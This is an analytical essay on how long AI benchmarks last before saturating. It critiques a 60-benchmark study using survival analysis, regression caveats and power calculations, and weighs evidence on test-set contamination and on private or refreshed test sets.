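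A made-up example shows how strong the illusion can be. Suppose researchers publish five benchmarks in January 2021 and five more in January 2025, and both groups have the same lifespans: 6, 12, 24, 36 and 48 months. By July 2026, all five of the older benchmarks have saturated, after an average of 25 months, but only two of the newer ones have, after an average of nine. Lifespans seem to have fallen by almost two-thirds, although they are the same in both groups.

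A survival curve avoids this mistake. It shows what share of benchmarks are still unsaturated at each age, and it uses the unfinished ones for as long as anyone has observed them. The standard way to estimate it is the Kaplan–Meier method:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

At each age $t_i$ when at least one benchmark saturates, $d_i$ is the number that saturate and $n_i$ is the number that were unsaturated and under observation just before. Multiplying the fractions that survive each step gives $S(t)$, the share still unsaturated at age $t$. For the ten made-up benchmarks, the calculation looks like this:

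| Age in months | Unsaturated and under observation | Saturate at this age | Share still unsaturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 12 | 8 | 2 | 60% |
| 24 | 3 | 1 | 40% |
| 36 | 2 | 1 | 20% |
| 48 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The number under observation falls from eight to three between the second and third rows because two benchmarks saturate at 12 months and the three unfinished ones from 2025 leave the calculation at 18 months, their age at the time of the analysis. The curve falls below 50% at 24 months, which is the true median lifespan. Using only the seven finished benchmarks would have given a median of 12 months.

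To test whether lifespans are shrinking, the analyst would draw a separate curve for each group and compare them at ages both have reached. In the example, both curves are at 80% after six months and 60% after 12, so there is no sign of a change. The newer group provides no evidence yet about what happens after 18 months. The analyst can use the same approach for most of the real benchmarks in the table, because some versions of it accept lifespans known only as a range, such as GSM8K's 14 to 26 months.

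Neither survival curves nor any other formula can correct for benchmarks missing from the data. If the analyst had forgotten the two older benchmarks that saturated within a year, the remaining three would have an average lifespan of 36 months. The analyst can avoid this error by starting from a complete list, such as every benchmark published at certain conferences in a given year, whether or not it became popular.

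The method also assumes that benchmarks that stop receiving new results would have lasted about as long as the others. This would be wrong if testers tend to retire a benchmark just before it saturates.

Benchmarks do not saturate independently, either. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. If one model can saturate three benchmarks at once, a sample of 60 benchmarks contains much less information than 60 independent cases would. Lifespans may also shorten for a while after a breakthrough and then lengthen again, so a trend based on a few years could be misleading. FrontierMath's builders worked hard to make it last, yet the host of Epoch AI's podcast described it as nearing saturation within one or two years.

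Nobody appears to have published a survival curve for AI benchmarks. The closest substitute is a snapshot of saturation by benchmark age from Akhtar and colleagues. By their index, 42.9% of benchmarks less than 24 months old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, notes that this trend is not statistically significant and calls it only suggestive.

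The small gap has at least two possible explanations. Newer benchmarks may be saturating faster, and so have almost caught up with the old ones. Or the old benchmarks in the sample may be unusually durable, because developers had already dropped most of those that saturated early. A single snapshot is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The lifespans of the six dated benchmarks have not collapsed from years to months. GSM8K, from 2021, lasted between 14 and 26 months, and GPQA Diamond, from 2023, lasted 24 months. Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025, had gone 17 months without a model reaching 90%, although faulty answers may be part of the reason. If MATH lasted around four years, lifespans may have declined moderately since 2021, but the evidence for that decline would depend on a single benchmark.

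## Age, popularity and number of questions

Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 benchmarks to find which properties are associated with saturation. Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors, while popularity, language and question templates made no clear difference. These results are less useful for predicting a new benchmark's lifespan than they may seem, because all benchmarks start at age zero and part of the effect of the number of questions comes from the formula for the saturation index.

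### How the study chose its benchmarks

The researchers started with 61 model cards and technical reports, in which developers describe a model and its test results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other major developers released these documents between January 2022 and November 2025. The researchers found 190 benchmarks mentioned in them, and a separate search of 186 highly cited papers added only two more.

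Akhtar and colleagues kept a benchmark from the developers' documents only if it appeared in at least five of them and had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure, text-only items and a leaderboard with enough recent results. They excluded BIG-Bench, a collection of hundreds of language tasks, because its leaderboard had too little data. They then searched for multilingual, templated and open-ended benchmarks so that each planned comparison would have enough cases. The final 60 benchmarks were between 1 and 114 months old, and their test sets ranged from a few items to hundreds of thousands.

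A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its release date, size, languages, answer format and known faults. A second person reviewed each entry, and the team then checked all the entries for consistency. Some mistakes remained, such as the wrong number of questions for GPQA Diamond. The February 2026 preprint also lists the 60 benchmarks twice, with MBPP and VizWiz in one list where the other has GLUE and FrontierMath. Such errors are unlikely to change the main results, but some comparisons involve so few benchmarks that two or three errors could matter.

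The study had six hypotheses about which benchmarks saturate faster:

| Expected to saturate faster | Expected to last longer | Benchmarks in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Public test sets | Private test sets | 52 public, 8 private |
| English only | Multilingual | 44 English only, 16 multilingual |
| Synthetic or partly synthetic questions | Questions written by people | 5 synthetic, 13 mixed, 42 human |
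| Closed answers, such as multiple choice | Open answers | 28 closed, 31 open |
| Older and widely used | Newer or less used | Ages from 1 to 114 months |
| Templated questions | Varied questions | 14 templated, 46 varied |

Secrecy and answer format made no clear difference, and expert-written benchmarks seemed to last somewhat longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

### Older benchmarks are slightly more saturated

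Akhtar and colleagues found an index of 0.9 or above for 14 of the 29 saturated benchmarks. The saturation rate was slightly higher for the oldest benchmarks (54.5%) than for the youngest (42.9%). The average index also rose only slightly with age, from 0.51 for benchmarks less than 24 months old to 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for those more than 60 months old.

A rough calculation shows why this trend is not statistically significant. The percentages and the age distribution imply that 12 of 22 older benchmarks were saturated, compared with either 9 of 21 or 12 of 28 newer ones. The gap is about 12 percentage points, with a standard error of 14 or 15 points. If two of the saturated older benchmarks had fallen just below the cut-off, the rates would have been 45% for older benchmarks and 43% for newer ones.

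Akhtar and colleagues attribute the trend to exposure. The longer a fixed test has been available, the more chances developers have had to tune their models to it, and the more likely its questions are to have ended up in training data. This probably happens to some extent, but there is a simpler explanation. Models have improved every year, so scores on a test would rise as it aged even if no developer had ever seen it.

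The age trend fits both explanations. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this in the June 2026 version of the paper, adding that the analysis "does not directly identify the causal mechanism". They are less careful in the conference slides, where they write that cumulative exposure "drives convergence".

### Popularity adds little once age is known

If exposure matters, popular benchmarks should be more saturated than obscure ones of the same age. Benchmarks with more citations do have a higher average index, but older papers have had more time to collect citations, so Akhtar and colleagues repeated the comparison while controlling for age.

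| Measure of popularity | Correlation with the index (ρ) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Growth in citations | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Appearances in developers' reports | 0.05 | 0.73 |

The correlation ρ runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship. None of the three results is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

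The correlation of 0.22 doesn't show that popularity is irrelevant, because the paper's citation chart covers only 53 of the benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.46, so the true correlation could be zero or moderately strong.

The result for developers' reports is closer to zero, but the sample makes it hard to interpret. Since most benchmarks had to appear in at least five reports to be included, the study mainly compares popular benchmarks with very popular ones. A better test of exposure would compare well-known benchmarks with ones that developers had never used, at the same age and starting difficulty.

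The popularity results count slightly against the exposure explanation. If repeated use of a test pushed the leading models' scores together, the tests that appear in the most reports should be the most saturated for their age, but the data show almost no sign of this. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that cumulative exposure matters and visibility does not. But age is their only measure of cumulative exposure, and age also reflects how much models have improved.

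### Language, templates and known faults

English-only benchmarks in the sample had a higher saturation rate than multilingual ones, but Akhtar and colleagues attribute most of the difference to age. The English-only benchmarks were 48.9 months old on average, compared with 32.9 months for the multilingual ones. English also makes up most of the training text of many models, often more than 85%, so one would expect them to master English tests first.

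The age trend seems too weak to explain much of a gap between English and multilingual benchmarks, though. The average index rose by only 0.09 between the youngest and oldest groups, whose average ages must be more than 36 months apart. If the trend is roughly linear, a 16-month difference in age accounts for at most 0.04 on the index, or about five percentage points in the saturation rate. Any larger gap would need another explanation, which could be chance, since only 16 benchmarks are multilingual.

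Two pairs of benchmarks in the sample would allow a better comparison. MGSM consists of translated GSM8K problems, and MMMLU is a translation of MMLU. The questions in each pair are much the same apart from language, so comparing the dates when models reached 90% on each version would remove most differences in content and difficulty. The translation's later release would still be a disadvantage, but the same models could be tested on both versions.

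Templated benchmarks build their questions from a fixed pattern, such as asking for the capital of one country after another. Models might learn the pattern quickly, which would shorten the benchmark's life. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between the 14 templated and 46 varied benchmarks (p = 0.10), and they conclude that template diversity alone does not delay saturation. With groups this small, however, the true saturation rates would have to differ by around 43 percentage points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so the comparison could have missed a considerable effect.

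Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented faults, such as contamination, wrong answers, ambiguous questions or an unstable test setup. These 40 had a higher saturation rate than the other 20, but they were also older, with an average age of 51.5 months compared with 30.9. Akhtar and colleagues suggest several explanations: models may exploit the faults, newer benchmarks may be better made, or people may have had more time to find problems in the older ones.

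Saturation can also lead people to look for faults that were there all along. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says the company checked the benchmark after progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions.

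A clean record may therefore only mean that nobody has looked closely. The study's example data list no known faults for GPQA Diamond, although Thompson put the ceiling of the wider GPQA set at about 80%. Faults that people find years later also can't help forecast a benchmark's lifespan on the day it comes out.

### The joint regression

Comparing one property at a time can mislead when the properties are correlated, as age and language are here. Akhtar and colleagues used a Bayesian regression, which estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant and gives a range of plausible values for each effect. The properties included age, test size, popularity, secrecy, answer format, templates, language, authorship and known faults.

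Age and test size had the most consistent effects. Popularity contributed a little, but its effect was not stable once age was in the model, and secrecy, answer format and templates had no reliable effect. Overall, the model had an R² of 0.884, with an uncertainty of 0.012. In a Bayesian regression, R² is usually

$$R^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the predictions}}{\text{variance of the predictions} + \text{variance of the errors}}$$

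An R² of 0.884 means the model accounts for about 88% of the variation between benchmarks. This is surprisingly high given that most properties had weak effects on their own and even age was not significant.

One reason for caution is that a regression with many predictors will always fit some noise. The paper's chart of the regression shows 20 coefficients for 60 benchmarks, including three for interactions, which let the effect of one property depend on another. If all 20 predictors were random numbers, an ordinary regression on 60 cases would have an average R² of 20/59, or 0.34. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to produce an R² of 0.884, and the standard correction for the number of predictors would reduce it only to about 0.82. A Bayesian model can behave somewhat differently, depending on how strongly its assumptions keep the coefficients near zero.

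But the correction assumes 60 independent cases, and many of these benchmarks are related. Six are versions of MMLU: the original, MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Redux, MMMLU, Global-MMLU and MMLU-Indic. Three more share material from GSM8K, and Terminal-Bench appears in two versions. The 60 benchmarks therefore provide less information than 60 independent ones would.

The outcomes in the chart also overlap, because the saturation index, its five bands and whether a benchmark counts as saturated all come from the same number. If the model estimates them together and uses one to help predict another, R² will be higher even though the benchmark's properties explain no more of the variation.

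Some of the predictors also measure nearly the same thing. The model has one coefficient for English-only benchmarks and another for the number of languages, as well as separate coefficients for "QA /MCQ" and "QA (MCQ)", which look like two spellings of one category. When predictors overlap this much, a regression can't reliably separate their effects. A property may then seem to have no effect because the regression has assigned its effect to a near-duplicate.

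Akhtar and colleagues report a second measure of fit, an AUROC of about 0.98. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen saturated benchmark a higher value than a randomly chosen unsaturated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The result is weaker evidence that saturation is predictable than it seems, because a model with 20 random predictors would reach roughly 0.84 on 60 cases if it were fitted and tested on the same cases.

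Both measures describe how well the model fits the benchmarks that the researchers used to build it. To test its predictions, they could fit it to 59 benchmarks, predict the remaining one, and repeat this for each benchmark. They would have to leave out related benchmarks together, such as MMLU and MMLU-Redux, because including one would make the other too easy to predict. A harder and more relevant test would be to fit the model to benchmarks released before 2024 and predict what happened to later ones.

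Even a regression that passed these tests might fail as a forecast because of how it uses age. Suppose a builder enters the properties of a new benchmark and sets its age to 24 months. The regression returns the index that a similar benchmark would have had if it had been 24 months old when the researchers collected their data. The builder wants to know the new benchmark's index two years from now, when AI models will be better, but the regression contains no information about how fast they will improve.

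### Why larger tests look less saturated

Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more items had lower saturation indices. Part of this follows from the formula. Taking the logarithm of the index gives

$$\ln(\text{index}) = -\frac{(s_1-s_5)^2}{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}\,\sqrt{n}$$

The fraction depends only on the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth-best score, $s_5$. If these stay the same while the number of items, $n$, grows, the right-hand side becomes more negative and the index falls. Quadrupling the number of items squares the index, which would lower LiveCodeBench's index from 0.77 to 0.59.

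The table below uses the published results for two benchmarks and changes only the number of items.

| Number of items | Index with MATH-500's scores | Index with LiveCodeBench's scores | Band for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.92 | Very high |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.77 | High |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.44 | Moderate |
| 100,000 | 0.29 | 0.07 | Low |

The benchmarks in the study cover about this range of sizes, so two of them could have identical leaderboards and still fall into opposite bands. Test size remains a predictor in the joint regression, as expected, because the outcome is calculated partly from the number of items.

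A reasonable defence of this is that a longer test can detect smaller differences between models, and Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as the loss of that ability. Using the square root of the number of items, rather than the number itself, also makes the built-in effect smaller.

The formula can also make the index rise with test length. If the top five models are equally good, their scores differ only by chance, and the gaps shrink as the test gets longer. They shrink faster than the standard error in the formula, so the index rises. If the models' errors are also independent, a typical gap gives an index of about 0.76 on a 100-item test and 0.97 on a 10,000-item test. The algebra therefore doesn't show how much of the observed relationship comes from the formula.

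A simple check would be to recalculate the index with the same number of items, say 1,000, for every benchmark, so that it depended only on the scores. If large benchmarks still looked less saturated, their size would probably indicate something useful, such as a wider range of topics or difficulty. The data are public. Majumdar, who reused them and added seven writing benchmarks, reports that the saturation analysis runs in seconds.

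The value of extra questions depends on how lifespan is defined. Adding 1,000 similar questions to GPQA Diamond would not have changed models' expected scores, so the first score above 90% would have come at about the same time. But the extra questions would have helped to distinguish the leading models after that. At a score of 95%, the sampling error is about 1.5 points with 198 questions and about half a point with 2,000. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests for this reason, along with harder questions and separate scores for different skills.

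### Why one snapshot doesn't give a lifespan

The study's hypotheses are about which benchmarks saturate faster, but its data show only which ones were saturated at one point in time. Two 48-month-old benchmarks would look the same in the data even if one had saturated after 6 months and the other after 36.

Statisticians call this current status data. It is a severe form of censoring, because even for a saturated benchmark the data give only an upper limit on the lifespan. With enough benchmarks of different ages, researchers can estimate typical lifespans from such data, but only if old and new benchmarks have similar lifespans and saturated benchmarks stay saturated.

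The age groups can't safely be read as one process over time, because lifespans may differ between the groups and a single new model that pulls ahead can move a benchmark out of the saturated group. If the groups did show one process, about 43% of benchmarks would saturate before they were 24 months old, and only about another 12% would saturate much later.

Akhtar and colleagues call for leaderboard data that track benchmarks continuously, and for studies that distinguish real saturation from temporary plateaus. They acknowledge that they treat each benchmark's properties as fixed, although its builders may refresh the questions or change the scoring. With the date of each record score, researchers could measure how long each benchmark took to saturate and relate that time to what its builders knew at publication.

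### Which benchmarks reach the sample

Akhtar and colleagues say that their sample may contain too many widely used benchmarks. The five-report rule makes this likely, because most benchmarks that developers mention never become widely used. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% were used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The figures don't transfer exactly, since Baack and colleagues studied press releases and blog posts, while model cards and technical reports may list more tests. Still, benchmarks that appear in five reports are probably an unusual minority.

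The rule is a problem for predicting lifespans because a benchmark needs time to collect five reports. Suppose ten benchmarks came out in 2019. Six saturated within a year, and developers dropped them after two reports each. The other four stayed in use, and two of them have since saturated. The true saturation rate is eight in ten, but a study with a five-report rule includes only the last four benchmarks and finds a rate of two in four. It also loses any evidence from the other six about why some tests fail early.

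The bias could also run in the opposite direction, since developers may keep reporting a familiar test after it saturates. Such tests easily pass the five-report rule and raise the saturation rate among older benchmarks. It is hard to tell which effect is larger without a list of all the benchmarks released each year.

The researchers added some benchmarks to fill gaps, which may bias comparisons between languages. A multilingual test found through a literature search may have fewer users and an older leaderboard than an English test taken from OpenAI's reports, so a difference in saturation between them may partly reflect how the researchers found them. Because of these additions, the share of saturated benchmarks in the sample (29 of 60) also does not estimate the saturation rate among all benchmarks, or even among those that developers commonly report.

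## Private and regularly refreshed test sets

Many benchmark builders keep their questions or answers secret, or replace the questions every few months, so that models cannot learn them in training. Both practices make scores more trustworthy, but there is little evidence that either makes a benchmark last much longer. Akhtar and colleagues found similar saturation in public and private benchmarks, but their sample had only four private ones, so they could have missed even a very large benefit.

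The argument that secrecy extends a benchmark's life has three steps:

1. Public test items end up in training data (contamination).
2. Models score higher on items they have seen in training.
3. Higher scores bring forward the date when the benchmark saturates.

There is good evidence of contamination, but it often raises the best models' scores only slightly. On a test where scores are rising quickly, that increase may shorten the benchmark's life by only a few months.

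### How test items get into training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, so a benchmark that anyone can download may become training material. *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2024) tested for this by removing a wrong option from MMLU questions and asking models to supply the missing text. GPT-4 reproduced the exact wording 57% of the time. Some wrong options are easy to guess, such as the next number in a series, but a rate that high is hard to explain if GPT-4 had never seen the questions.

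Researchers can also leak test items by evaluating a model on them. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu et al., 2024) reviewed papers that had evaluated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks in ways that allowed OpenAI to train on them. This doesn't show that OpenAI did so. Private benchmarks carry a similar risk, because anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to its developer's servers.

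The trade publication IT Brief reports that an analysis by NE2NE found contamination in 57.3% of 4,590 model-question pairs. The analysis covered 17 models and 18 public benchmarks, which works out to an average of 15 questions per benchmark. The full sample may be enough to estimate a rough overall rate, but 15 questions per benchmark are too few to show which benchmarks have leaked most.

Keeping a test set private does not prevent contamination if its items were public before the builders collected them. *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences, found that 38% of them reuse existing benchmarks or exams. These benchmarks may already be contaminated when they are released.

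### How much contamination raises scores

The most direct way to measure the effect is to write new problems that match an old test and see whether models do worse on them. Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They commissioned more than 1,000 problems of the same style and difficulty and kept them private. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to drop more, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause.

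But many of the frontier models showed hardly any drop. A benchmark saturates when the best models reach the ceiling, so if contamination mainly helps weaker models, it distorts the lower part of a leaderboard without changing the saturation date much.

The effect can be larger on other tests. For *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes and colleagues (2024) wrote a new version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and compared 20 models on both versions. Some models' scores on the original were inflated by as much as 16 points.

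A lower score on a fresh copy doesn't prove contamination, because the copy may be harder. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a photo-recognition benchmark, by following the original procedure. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set. But the models that did best on the old set also did best on the new one, and each gain on the old set came with a larger gain on the new. If the gains had come from years of tuning to the old test, we would expect them to be smaller on the new one. The researchers concluded that the new photos were slightly harder.

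Competitions on the website Kaggle offer older evidence on a related worry, that developers can tune a model to a hidden test just by submitting to it repeatedly. During a competition, entrants can submit many times and see their scores on one hidden set, while a second hidden set decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores across more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This suggests that repeated scoring alone causes limited overfitting. The finding doesn't apply to models that have seen the test answers, because Kaggle entrants never saw them.

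### From inflated scores to lost months

A simple calculation shows how much contamination could shorten a lifespan. Suppose a model would score $p$ on unseen items, a share $c$ of the items has leaked, and the model gets every leaked item right. Its observed score is then

$$s = p + c(1-p)$$

Leaked items raise the score only on questions the model would otherwise have failed, so the inflation shrinks as the model improves. Suppose also that the best model's true score starts at 50% and rises by two points a month, which is close to the pace on GPQA Diamond. The table shows when the observed score reaches 90%.

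| Share of items leaked | True score when the observed score reaches 90% | Months after release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 20 |
| 10% | 89% | 19 |
| 30% | 86% | 18 |
| 50% | 80% | 15 |

Even if half the items leak on the first day, the benchmark loses only a quarter of its life, and probably less, since models do not memorize all of their training data. The same score inflation takes more time off the life of a test whose scores rise slowly. The best MMLU score took up to four years to rise from about 44% to 90%, so ten points of inflation could have made it reach 90% as much as ten months sooner.

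If a benchmark's life ends when it can no longer separate the best models, contamination could either shorten or extend it. When every leading model has learned the same leaked items, the formula shrinks the gaps between their scores by the factor $1-c$. With half the items leaked, a four-point gap becomes two points, and the test stops separating the leaders sooner. But if only one developer's model has learned those items, two models with the same true score of 80% could end up ten points apart. The benchmark would still seem to separate the best models, although the gap would come entirely from the leak.

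### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-known case of a benchmark that a developer abandoned partly because of contamination. OpenAI helped create this set of 500 software repair tasks by removing faulty tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench. In February 2026, 18 months after the set's release, OpenAI announced that it would stop using it. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

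One reason was the faulty tests its audit had found. The other was that scores increasingly reflected what models had seen in training instead of their general coding ability. The tasks and their original fixes come from public software projects, so a model can learn the expected solution without seeing the benchmark.

These two faults can interact. The audit's figures imply that at least about 82 of the 500 tasks had flawed tests. A model that failed all 82 and passed the rest would score about 84%. Four months later, Anthropic reported a score of 95.5%, which means the model failed only 22 or 23 tasks. Even if all of those had flawed tests, the model must have passed about 60 other tasks with flawed tests.

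It seems likely that the model had memorised some of the repairs, though this doesn't prove it. A flawed test may require a particular function name, for example, and a better model might infer the name from the rest of the code. If memorisation did lift the score from the mid-80s to 95.5%, it also made the score pass 90% sooner.

The case partly supports the argument for secrecy, since people may stop using a benchmark they believe is contaminated before scores reach the ceiling. But hiding the list of 500 tasks would not have prevented contamination, because the underlying code was already public. The builders would have needed code that had never been on the web.

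### Comparing public and private benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues expected public benchmarks to saturate faster than private ones. They found no statistically meaningful difference between the two in the saturation index, which rises towards 1 as the top models' scores converge. Keeping the test set private also had no reliable effect in the joint regression. They rejected the hypothesis, and the conference slides list private test sets under "Myth Busting", described as having "no protective effect once distributional characteristics become known".

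The February 2026 preprint behind this result labels eight benchmarks as private and 52 as public, while the June version labels four as private and 56 as public. The AI researcher Florian Brand re-analysed the data in June 2026 and found that several of the "private" labels were wrong. Brand corrected them, extended the comparison to 118 datasets, and still found no sign that private benchmarks lasted longer.

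Benchmarks are easy to mislabel because some are only partly private. GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, has public test questions but private answers. It also has a public validation set with answers, which many researchers use for testing, so it could reasonably count as public or private. Mislabelling also makes real differences look smaller. If four of eight "private" benchmarks are actually public, the group's average will show only about half of any true effect.

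With four private benchmarks, the study could hardly have found a difference. Suppose the index has a standard deviation of 0.35 within each group, which is plausible for a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and has many values near both ends. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$SE = 0.35\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{56}} \approx 0.18$$

A true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.51, for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The average index in the study is between 0.5 and 0.6, so private benchmarks would need an average close to zero to differ by that much. For comparison, the average index differed by only 0.09 between the youngest and oldest benchmarks.

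The count of saturated benchmarks shows the same problem even more clearly. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were saturated. If secrecy made no difference, there would be about a 6.5% chance that none of four randomly chosen benchmarks were saturated. So even if none of the four private benchmarks had been saturated, the result would not have been statistically significant at the 5% level.

A larger sample helps only if it includes more private benchmarks. The table repeats the calculation, with the same assumed spread, for both versions of the labels and for two possible splits of 118 datasets.

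| Private benchmarks | Public benchmarks | Difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 52 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 106 | 0.30 |
| 24 | 94 | 0.22 |

Even with 24 private benchmarks, a study could easily miss an effect of 0.1 or 0.2. Brand's extension makes it less likely that secrecy has a huge effect, but a moderate one is still possible. Nobody has shown that secrecy helps, but it would go too far to call the benefit a myth.

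Akhtar replied that hiding the items may not help when developers can train on similar tasks. A developer who knows that a secret test consists of competition mathematics can train a model on thousands of published competition problems. The model then improves at the whole category, including the secret items, without any leak. Some of this improvement is real skill, so the higher score may be valid, but the benchmark still saturates. If this is the main way benchmarks saturate, secrecy should matter most for tests with unusual items that developers find hard to imitate.

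### Scoring secrecy as a benefit

BenchRisk, a system for rating how much people can rely on a benchmark, reflects the opposite view. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 ways to reduce those risks. They used the list to score 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including longevity.

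Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1, based on expert judgement, and an initial likelihood of 1. A benchmark earns points for precautions that lower either number. For example, letting developers run the test as often as they like is a failure with a severity of 0.8. Restricting access reduces the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark gains 0.56 points. AILuminate, a safety benchmark that restricts access, gets these points, while WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, gets none.

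The longevity scores of some well-known benchmarks are as follows:

| Benchmark | BenchRisk longevity score |
|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 |
| ARC-AGI, private version | 52 |
| MMLU | 11 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 |
| ARC-AGI, public version | 9 |
| GPQA | 5 |
| GSM8K | 5 |

Only AILuminate and the private ARC-AGI score above 28. McGregor and colleagues argue that all the low scorers would last substantially longer if they were kept more confidential. They attribute the low scores to the builders' goals, since most of these benchmarks come from academic researchers, whose conferences encourage publishing data so that others can reproduce the results.

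The longevity score measures precautions, so it is not evidence that the precautions work. The link between secrecy and a long life comes from the severities and reductions that experts chose. Those judgements also vary. When five of the researchers independently scored one benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. AILuminate, which scored highest, also shares an author with BenchRisk.

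Known benchmark lifespans give the longevity score little support. MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam both score 11 out of 100, but MMLU took up to four years to reach 90% and outlasted most of its successors. Frontier models gained 30 points on Humanity's Last Exam in one year.

McGregor and colleagues looked for a link in seven benchmarks that were at least a year old and had a human baseline. They tracked how much of the gap to a perfect score models had closed by the time one first beat the baseline. Progress was slowest on the private version of ARC-AGI, where scores improved comparatively little between 2019 and mid-2024. The researchers say the sample is "far too small to make conclusions", and it contains only one benchmark with a high longevity score. ARC-AGI's builder also designed its puzzles to be hard for models to solve from memory, so its long life may have had nothing to do with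 secrecy.

ARC-AGI allows a better comparison because its hidden and public puzzles are of the same type and age. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on 100 hidden puzzles and 400 public ones. It kept the hidden puzzles off the web but sent them to commercial models.

| Computing budget | Hidden puzzles | Public puzzles | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 75.7% | 82.8% | 1.5 |
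| Higher | 87.5% | 91.5% | 1.1 |

The model did slightly better on the public puzzles, but both gaps could be due to chance. Whatever the true difference, keeping puzzles hidden did not prevent the breakthrough, which came on both sets at once. This fits Akhtar's explanation, because OpenAI had trained o3 on most of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles.

### Replacing the questions

Some benchmark builders publish their questions but keep replacing them. LiveBench covers mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills, and takes many of its questions from recent sources, such as new competitions and research papers. LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contest websites and records when each one appeared, so testers can score a model using only problems published after the model's training data ends.

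The dates have helped expose contamination. LiveCodeBench found that one of the DeepSeek models did much worse on problems that the contest site LeetCode published after the model's release. A sudden drop at that point is hard to explain unless the model had seen some of the earlier problems.

However, refreshing the test set has not kept the top models' scores apart. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both count as saturated, with saturation indices of 0.99 and 0.77 respectively. The best models on LiveBench score about 79%.

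LiveBench's top models are hard to tell apart, even if all 1,000 questions count as independent. This is probably stagnation, and a better model could still pull ahead. LiveCodeBench is in the saturated group only because the index uses the square root of the test size, so its place there is weak evidence against refreshing test sets.

Akhtar and colleagues still recommend regular updates, a recommendation that may be right but doesn't come from their data. They name BIG-Bench and Dynabench, a platform where people keep writing questions to fool current models, as examples of designs that resist saturation. Neither is among the 60 benchmarks in the study, and the two refreshed benchmarks they discuss in detail both count as saturated.

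Whether refreshing extends a benchmark's life depends mainly on how hard the new questions are. If they are as hard as the old ones, they remove only the score inflation caused by contamination. In the example where scores rise by two points a month, complete protection would add two months if 30% of the items would otherwise have leaked. New questions hard enough to lower every model's score by ten points would add another five months, and the builders can raise the difficulty again in later refreshes. LiveBench's builders deliberately add harder tasks over time.

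Refreshing the questions extends a benchmark's life but makes scores from different versions hard to compare. A score of 79% on this year's questions may show more ability than 85% on last year's, so testers have to run old models on the new set to measure progress. A lifespan forecast also has to specify whether it is about one version or the whole series, because each version might last six months while the series continues for years.

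Scoring models only on recent problems makes each model's result fairer but leaves fewer problems to score. At a score of 80%, the sampling error is 1.3 points with 1,000 problems and 3.3 points with 150, so the smaller set is worse at separating the leading models. If a benchmark's lifespan is defined as how long it can separate those models, this precaution against contamination can shorten it.

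### Valid scores and long lives

Protecting a score's validity and extending a benchmark's life are different goals. The final hidden test set in a Kaggle competition gives a trustworthy ranking because the organisers use it only once, but this also means its useful life ends in a day. MMLU remained useful for years even though models had probably seen many of its questions.

The evidence that secrecy helps is much stronger when the goal is validity. The fresh copies of GSM8K and TruthfulQA showed that some models' scores on the public questions were too high, which nobody could have established from those questions alone. Humanity's Last Exam uses secrecy for this purpose, with most questions published and some held back to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones.

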